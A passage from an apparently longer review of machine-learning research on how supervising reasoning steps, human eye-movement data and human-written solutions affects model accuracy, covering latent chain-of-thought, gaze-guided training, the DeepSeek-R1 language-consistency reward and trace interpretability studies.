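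Supervising exact states inside a transformer had little benefit in *ORION* (Gokul and Meher, 2026), which trained models on sequences of up to four paper folds or grid shifts and tested them on five to eight. Changing how the model encodes token positions raised accuracy on the longer folding problems from 2.1% to 65.1%, and adding state supervision raised it to 66.7%. On grid shifts, the supervision added 2.4 points. Gokul and Meher report that random and shuffled targets did much worse than correct ones on problems that were both longer and larger. But these controls scored about the same as models without the new position encoding, including a model with no extra targets, so the comparison can't show that the targets had to be correct.

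### Steps that never become text

Some models reason in hidden representations instead of words. Before answering, the model computes a series of vectors and feeds each one back into itself. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) examines how to train these vectors when nobody knows what the right ones would be.

Their most useful method introduces the vectors gradually. The model starts with a written solution. Training replaces the first step with a vector while the model still writes the remaining steps, then replaces the second step, and so on until no text remains. Each vector therefore has to contain what the model needs for the next step.

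They also tried adding a loss that ties each vector Lₜ to the written step Sₜ it replaces. One version matches numbers directly:

‖Lₜ − eₜ‖²

where eₜ is the average of the vectors that represent the step's tokens. The other trains a separate decoder D to recover the text of the step from the vector:

−log D(Sₜ | Lₜ)

The first loss specifies the exact vector, while the second allows any vector from which the decoder can recover the step. These results are for GPT-2, a small language model, on grade-school math problems.

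| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only, no reasoning | 18.7% |
| Hidden reasoning, answer supervised | 18.3% |
| Hidden reasoning, answer supervised, text recoverable | 18.2% |
| Hidden reasoning, steps replaced gradually | 31.2% |
| The same, with vectors matched to the text | 23.2% |
| The same, with text recoverable | 39.1% |
| Written reasoning | 43.1% |

Extra computation didn't help when only the answer was supervised. This is evidence against the idea that a model always learns to use additional steps, though six vectors are far fewer than the thousands of tokens in a maze trace. The training signal reached mainly the first vector and faded over the rest. A larger model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, showed the same pattern. It scored 33.0% with the answer alone, 33.8% with hidden reasoning when only the answer was supervised, and 60.2% with written steps.

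Requiring each vector to contain its step also did nothing by itself. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model stored enough about the step for the decoder to recover it, but didn't use that information when answering. Once the gradual training had made later steps depend on the earlier vectors, the same requirement added 3.7 points, and using two vectors per step added another 4.2. Some of these gains depend on details of training. The gradual method scored 31.2% when the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) was reset each time a new vector was added, but only 24.7% without the resets.

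Matching the vectors to the text lowered the score by 8 points. Both added losses used the same valid steps, so the drop came from how strictly the model had to copy them. On ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, the gradual method without either loss scored 97.4%, compared with 80.8% for written reasoning, so turning steps into text isn't always the best way to use them. All of these tests were in-distribution, and none of the models trained on wrong steps. Swapping the steps between problems during gradual training would show whether the hidden vectors need valid content or only a more even training signal.

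## When does closer imitation of people lower performance?

Closer imitation lowers performance when a model has to copy habits that only make sense for people, or learn from records that leave out steps it needs. Training on human text that is very unlike the model's own can also help less than other training. The clearest evidence is an eye-tracking study in which a model that had to account for every human fixation did worse than one trained without gaze data. Using gaze only as an optional guide did not lower performance.

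### Six ways to use the same eye movements

Sarch and colleagues tracked the eyes of 58 people as they read charts, counted objects and searched crowded images. They collected 7,109 trials and used 6,411 for training. A large model, the annotator, wrote reasoning traces in which each step gives the coordinates of a place in the image. The researchers didn't give it the right answers, and they discarded traces with wrong answers, contradictions or repetition. A much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, then learned to write such traces from the image and question alone.

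The training sets differed in how the annotator used the gaze. In the strictest one, the annotator had to write a step for every fixation. In another, it could choose a subset of the fixations but couldn't add other places. In a third, gaze was an optional guide, so the annotator could ignore any fixation and add any place. One control gave the annotator no gaze, and another required a step for every fixation but took the fixations from a different trial. The last set didn't use the annotator and combined the raw fixations with what participants had said aloud.

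To measure how human-like a trained model was, the researchers compared the places it named with the places where people had looked:

alignment = (1/N) Σⱼ log₂(q(hⱼ) / u)

Here hⱼ is the location of human fixation j, and N is the number of fixations. The map q has a blurred spot around each place the model named, and u is the value of an even map. A score of 0 means the model's map predicts human fixations no better than an even one, and each additional point means it predicts them twice as well. Human fixations score 1.97 at predicting other human fixations. The score ignores the order and duration of fixations.

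After this training, most versions went through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewarded correct answers and formatting but not human-like gaze. Accuracy is the average over six benchmarks.

| Training data | Accuracy | Alignment | Accuracy after RL | Alignment after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 55.5% | 0.46 | 66.7% | 0.60 |
| Raw gaze and spoken thoughts | 50.2% | 0.96 | 63.3% | 1.02 |
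| A step for every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| The same, shuffled gaze | 55.8% | 0.01 | not tested | not tested |
| A chosen subset of fixations | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| Gaze as an optional guide | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |

Training without gaze raised accuracy by almost 9 points, presumably because the small model was learning from a much larger one, so the harm from imitation is clearest in comparison with that version. Before RL, requiring a step for every fixation lowered accuracy by 8.3 points relative to it and using a subset of fixations lowered accuracy by 1.4, while using fixations as an optional guide raised it by 1.1.

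All the versions learned with the same kind of loss, so a badly chosen λ can't explain these differences. The cleanest comparison is between using every fixation and using a subset, because the annotator followed the same three-stage procedure for both. The annotator used a simpler procedure for the optional guide and the version without gaze, which might explain part of the gap between the guide and the subset.

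When the model had to take a step for every fixation, gaze from the wrong trial gave the same accuracy as gaze from the right one. This suggests that the requirement caused most of the loss in accuracy and that where people had looked made little difference. When gaze was an optional guide, using gaze from the wrong trial lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 63.4%. Gaze from the right trial therefore seems to have contained some useful information, but it raised accuracy by only 1.1 points over no gaze. The published margins of error come from repeated evaluations of the same trained model, so they don't show how much accuracy would vary between training runs.

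RL reduced the performance loss from strict imitation but didn't eliminate it. The model trained on every fixation reached 65.3%, less than the original model reached with RL alone. It also wasn't the most human-like model after RL, which left its alignment unchanged but raised the optional-guide model's from 0.84 to 1.15. Even the model trained without gaze became more aligned, so some human-like looking seems to come from learning to do these tasks well.

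The model with the optional guide and the one without gaze both scored 68.8% after RL, but the guided model pointed to the right place more often. A judge model checked one randomly chosen point from each of 1,500 answers and rated 84.1% of the guided model's points as on or near their target, compared with 79.8% without gaze. In 74.9% of cases, the guided model's point was correct and the image supported the claim that came with it, compared with 70.5% without gaze. Two people who checked a sample mostly agreed with the judge.

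Better pointing makes it easier for a reader to check the model's claims against the image. But it didn't produce more right answers, and it doesn't prove that the model's answers depend on the places it names. The benchmarks cover the same three kinds of task as the training data, so they don't test whether gaze helps on new kinds of task.

The order was the same with two other small models. Gemma 3 4B fell from 40.9% to 36.6% with a step for every fixation, but rose to 43.6% with the optional guide. MiMo-VL-7B fell from 53.1% to 38.1% with raw gaze and spoken thoughts, but rose to 62.0% with the guide. Neither experiment included a version without gaze, so the gains could come entirely from the annotator.

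At least four things can make imitation costly, and each calls for a different test.

| Cause | What goes wrong | A test that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Human limits | The record includes steps that people need but the model doesn't | Remove those steps and keep the rest |
| Unfamiliar style | The model finds the text improbable, so it is harder to learn from | Reword the text without changing its content |
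| Missing information | People leave out steps that the model needs | Add the steps in the same style |
| An overly strict loss | The model can't depart from the record even where that would help | Keep the record but accept looser matches |

### Human limits

A model has less need than a person to look back at things, because the image and its own earlier steps remain in its input. Participants in the eye-tracking experiment could place markers on objects they had counted, which reduced the demands on their memory, but they still looked back many times.

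The model that learned from every fixation picked up the habit of going back over earlier observations. After RL, the share of its traces that included this was 54.8 percentage points higher than for the original model. For the optional-guide model, the increase was 2.8 points. Sarch and colleagues say that the habit often led to confusion and repeated loops in the model that learned from every fixation.

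Accuracy fell most on counting, where a person who loses track has to start again. After RL, the every-fixation model scored 65.7% on counting, compared with 74.0% for the model trained without gaze. It was 2.4 points behind on charts and level on visual search. Memory limits could explain this pattern, but counting may also suffer most because counting one object twice makes the answer wrong.

Other human habits persisted without lowering performance. Compared with the original model, the optional-guide model divided tasks into smaller parts more often, by 18.7 percentage points, and checked finished results slightly less often. The model trained without gaze divided tasks less often and checked results more often, by 25.7 points. These two models reached the same accuracy, so neither habit was clearly better for these tasks.

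### Unfamiliar style

A correct human solution can also be a poor training example because the model would rarely write anything like it. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained small models on competition problems from MATH, using either human-written solutions or solutions written by other models. On 500 test problems, Gemma-2-2B's best accuracy was 17% with human solutions and 23% with model-written ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 19% and 23%.

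Training on the human solutions didn't lower these models' scores below their starting points of 17% and 19%, measured with four worked examples in the prompt. Their performance was lower only in comparison with the improvement they would have made with other training data.

Chandra and colleagues use a model's loss at the start of training to estimate how close a text is to the model's own writing. The loss is the average of −log p over the text's tokens, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. Gemma-2-2B's loss was 0.86 on human solutions and 0.57 on solutions from a larger Gemma model, which means it gave a typical token a probability of about 42% in the human text and 57% in the larger model's text.

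They then varied the correctness of the solutions. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B.

| Solutions used for training | Starting loss | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.86 | 17% |
| Model-written, right answers | 0.57 | 23% |
| Model-written, wrong answers | 0.58 | 19% |
| Right answers, with 25% replaced by badly flawed solutions | 0.55 | 18% |
| Right answers, with 50% replaced | 0.59 | 14% |
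| Badly flawed solutions only | 0.59 | 8% |

Training on model-written solutions with wrong answers worked slightly better than training on correct human-written ones, partly because many of the wrong solutions were mostly right. For example, one problem asks how many ways a student can choose four courses, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. One model-written solution divided the problem into the right cases but miscounted two of them, giving 15 instead of 9. Another reached 9 by counting the same case three times. Keeping only solutions with right answers would discard the first solution and keep the second, even though the first has better reasoning.

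The last row shows that a familiar style isn't enough. The researchers created the badly flawed solutions by asking the larger model for nonsense, such as multiplying a number of lemons by its own square root. This text was as familiar to the small model as the good solutions, but training on it cut accuracy to 8%. Correctness matters much more than a little when the style is the same. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, training on solutions with right answers gave 34% to 38% accuracy, while training on solutions with wrong answers gave 16% to 21%.

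The best test of style has the larger model paraphrase the human solutions without adding details. This raised accuracy from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B, where the paraphrases gave higher accuracy than any other training set. It also helped all three models tested on programming problems.

But style may not explain the whole gain. Paraphrasing only reduced the smaller model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the text, from 4.00 to 3.87. In the published example, the paraphrase also states the formula for the area of a circle, which the human solution uses without stating, and ends with a standard sentence giving the final answer. So part of the benefit might come from more explicit steps or a more consistent format.

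The accuracy figures also call for caution because they are the best that each model reached at any point in training. Llama-3.1-8B reached 23% both when trained on its own right-answer solutions and when trained on the larger Gemma model's wrong-answer ones. Averaged over training, the first set gave 19% and the second 15%, compared with 17% for human solutions, so the evidence for training on wrong-answer solutions is weak for this model. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already scored 53% without examples, reached 56% with human solutions and did no better with any others.

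Developers sometimes make a model's writing more human-readable on purpose. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned mainly from rewards for correct answers, often mixed English and Chinese in its traces. For its successor, R1, the company added a *language-consistency reward*, which *DeepSeek-R1* defines as

words in the target language / all words in the trace

If 80 of 100 words are in the target language, the reward is 0.8, which is added to the reward for the answer. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward kept the language stable, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores.

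*Think Natively* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in a multilingual model. Removing a language-consistency reward raised accuracy, but the model then answered every question in English. Someone who asked in another language may prefer a less accurate answer in that language. Both results concern readability more than human thought, since bilingual people also mix languages.

Kambhampati and colleagues cite a larger drop as evidence that human-looking reasoning traces lower accuracy. Before reinforcement learning, R1 was trained on several thousand examples of conversational, human-like thinking. CNMO is a mathematics competition like AIME, GPQA is a set of advanced science questions, and the last column gives a rating from programming contests.

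| Stage | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 1444 |
| R1 after human-like examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 66.1% | 1534 |
| R1 after its first RL | 74.0% | 73.9% | 70.7% | 1687 |
| Finished R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% | 2029 |

The drop between the first two rows is weak evidence that closer imitation lowers performance. R1 started from the same base model as R1-Zero, and at the second stage it hadn't yet had any RL, so the comparison mostly shows how much RL helps. DeepSeek attributes the lower scores to the small number of examples. The finished R1 beat R1-Zero on AIME and programming but scored lower on CNMO and GPQA. Its training also differed in many other ways, so these scores can't isolate the effect of human-like thinking. The 7-billion-parameter test is better evidence, and it showed only a small drop in performance.

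### Missing information

People leave out steps that seem obvious to them, so even a record that is easy to read may omit what a model needs to learn. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without human solutions partly because, it says, they often lack explicit reflection and checking. In the eye-tracking study, participants varied a lot in how much they explained aloud, which may be why raw gaze with spoken thoughts did worse than gaze with a written step for every fixation.

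*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compares how useful reasoning traces are for training with how clear they are to people. One question in the study asks where a man worked while he was employed at Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The model has to find the fact that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. DeepSeek's R1 wrote some of the traces, GPT-4o-mini wrote others by summarizing or explaining R1's, and a simple program generated the rest. The program's traces state only the kind of time relation and the relevant fact.

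A hundred people rated the traces, with 25 seeing each kind. They rated how well the reasoning helped them understand the model's conclusion, giving the program's traces 4.86 out of 5 and R1's traces 3.31. The summaries and explanations scored between the two. People also found R1's long traces much more mentally demanding than the program's (4.65 against 2.31). Yet training on R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, and training on the program's traces gave the lowest.

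Missing information is a likely reason. The program's traces give the result of comparing the dates without showing the comparison, and they contain only about 45 words. But the traces also differ in length, style and source, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Nobody wrote any of them by hand, so the lower performance came with making traces clear to people, which isn't quite the same as imitating people.

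A second experiment compared the program's correct traces with incorrect ones in the same format, always followed by the right answer.

| Dataset and model | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time questions, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Time questions, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Time questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Web search questions, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
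| Web search questions, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Short stories, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Short stories, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Bhambri and colleagues reasonably conclude that correct traces don't reliably improve answers, though correct traces beat incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons. The two clearest exceptions are the small models' results on time questions. After training on correct traces, Qwen3-1.7B named the right time relation in only 47% of cases. Such mistakes can mislead a model that has learned to rely on its trace, while a model trained on incorrect traces may learn to ignore its trace. The larger Llama model wrote better traces and did better when trained on correct traces than on incorrect ones. A more capable model also benefited from correct traces in the maze experiments.

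### An overly strict loss

Good human data can still do harm if the loss demands too close a match. Suppose a person reading a chart looks at a curve and its label (a share of 0.49 each) and hardly at the axis or the background (0.01 each), because they can read the axis out of the corner of their eye. A model that sees less well away from its focus might do better with attention of 0.4 on the curve, 0.4 on the label and 0.2 on the axis. The divergence D(A‖G) from the person's gaze is then

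2 · 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.49) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.01) ≈ 0.44

With λ = 1, looking at the axis lowers the total loss only if it reduces the answer loss by more than 0.44, for example by raising the probability of the right answer from 60% to about 93%. Training would discourage the model from looking at the axis for a smaller improvement, even though that improvement would be useful. A looser loss could require only that 70% of the attention fall where the person looked, so the model could put the rest on the axis without penalty.

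The clearest experimental case is hidden reasoning, where training a model to match the written steps exactly lowered accuracy, while a looser loss based on the same steps raised it. Too large a λ can also cancel the benefit of good data, as happened in the GazeAct robot study.

Training examples can also require strict imitation. When every fixation needed a step, the annotator could not remove repeated looks. When the steps were limited to a subset of the fixations, it could not add a place that people had seen without looking at it directly. An exact match is less risky when the record comes from a correct algorithm, but a network may still have a better way to do the task, as the sorting experiments suggested.

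### Where resemblance cost nothing

Like the optional-guide model, Knights's vision transformer and the networks trained with the neural harmonizer became more human-like without losing accuracy. In most tests, the models trained on simulated human similarity judgments did too.

Similarity judgments and the optional guide both left some freedom in how closely to follow people. Knights's transformer changed only a little, but an equivalent procedure badly hurt ResNet-50, so a human signal that is harmless for one kind of network can harm another.
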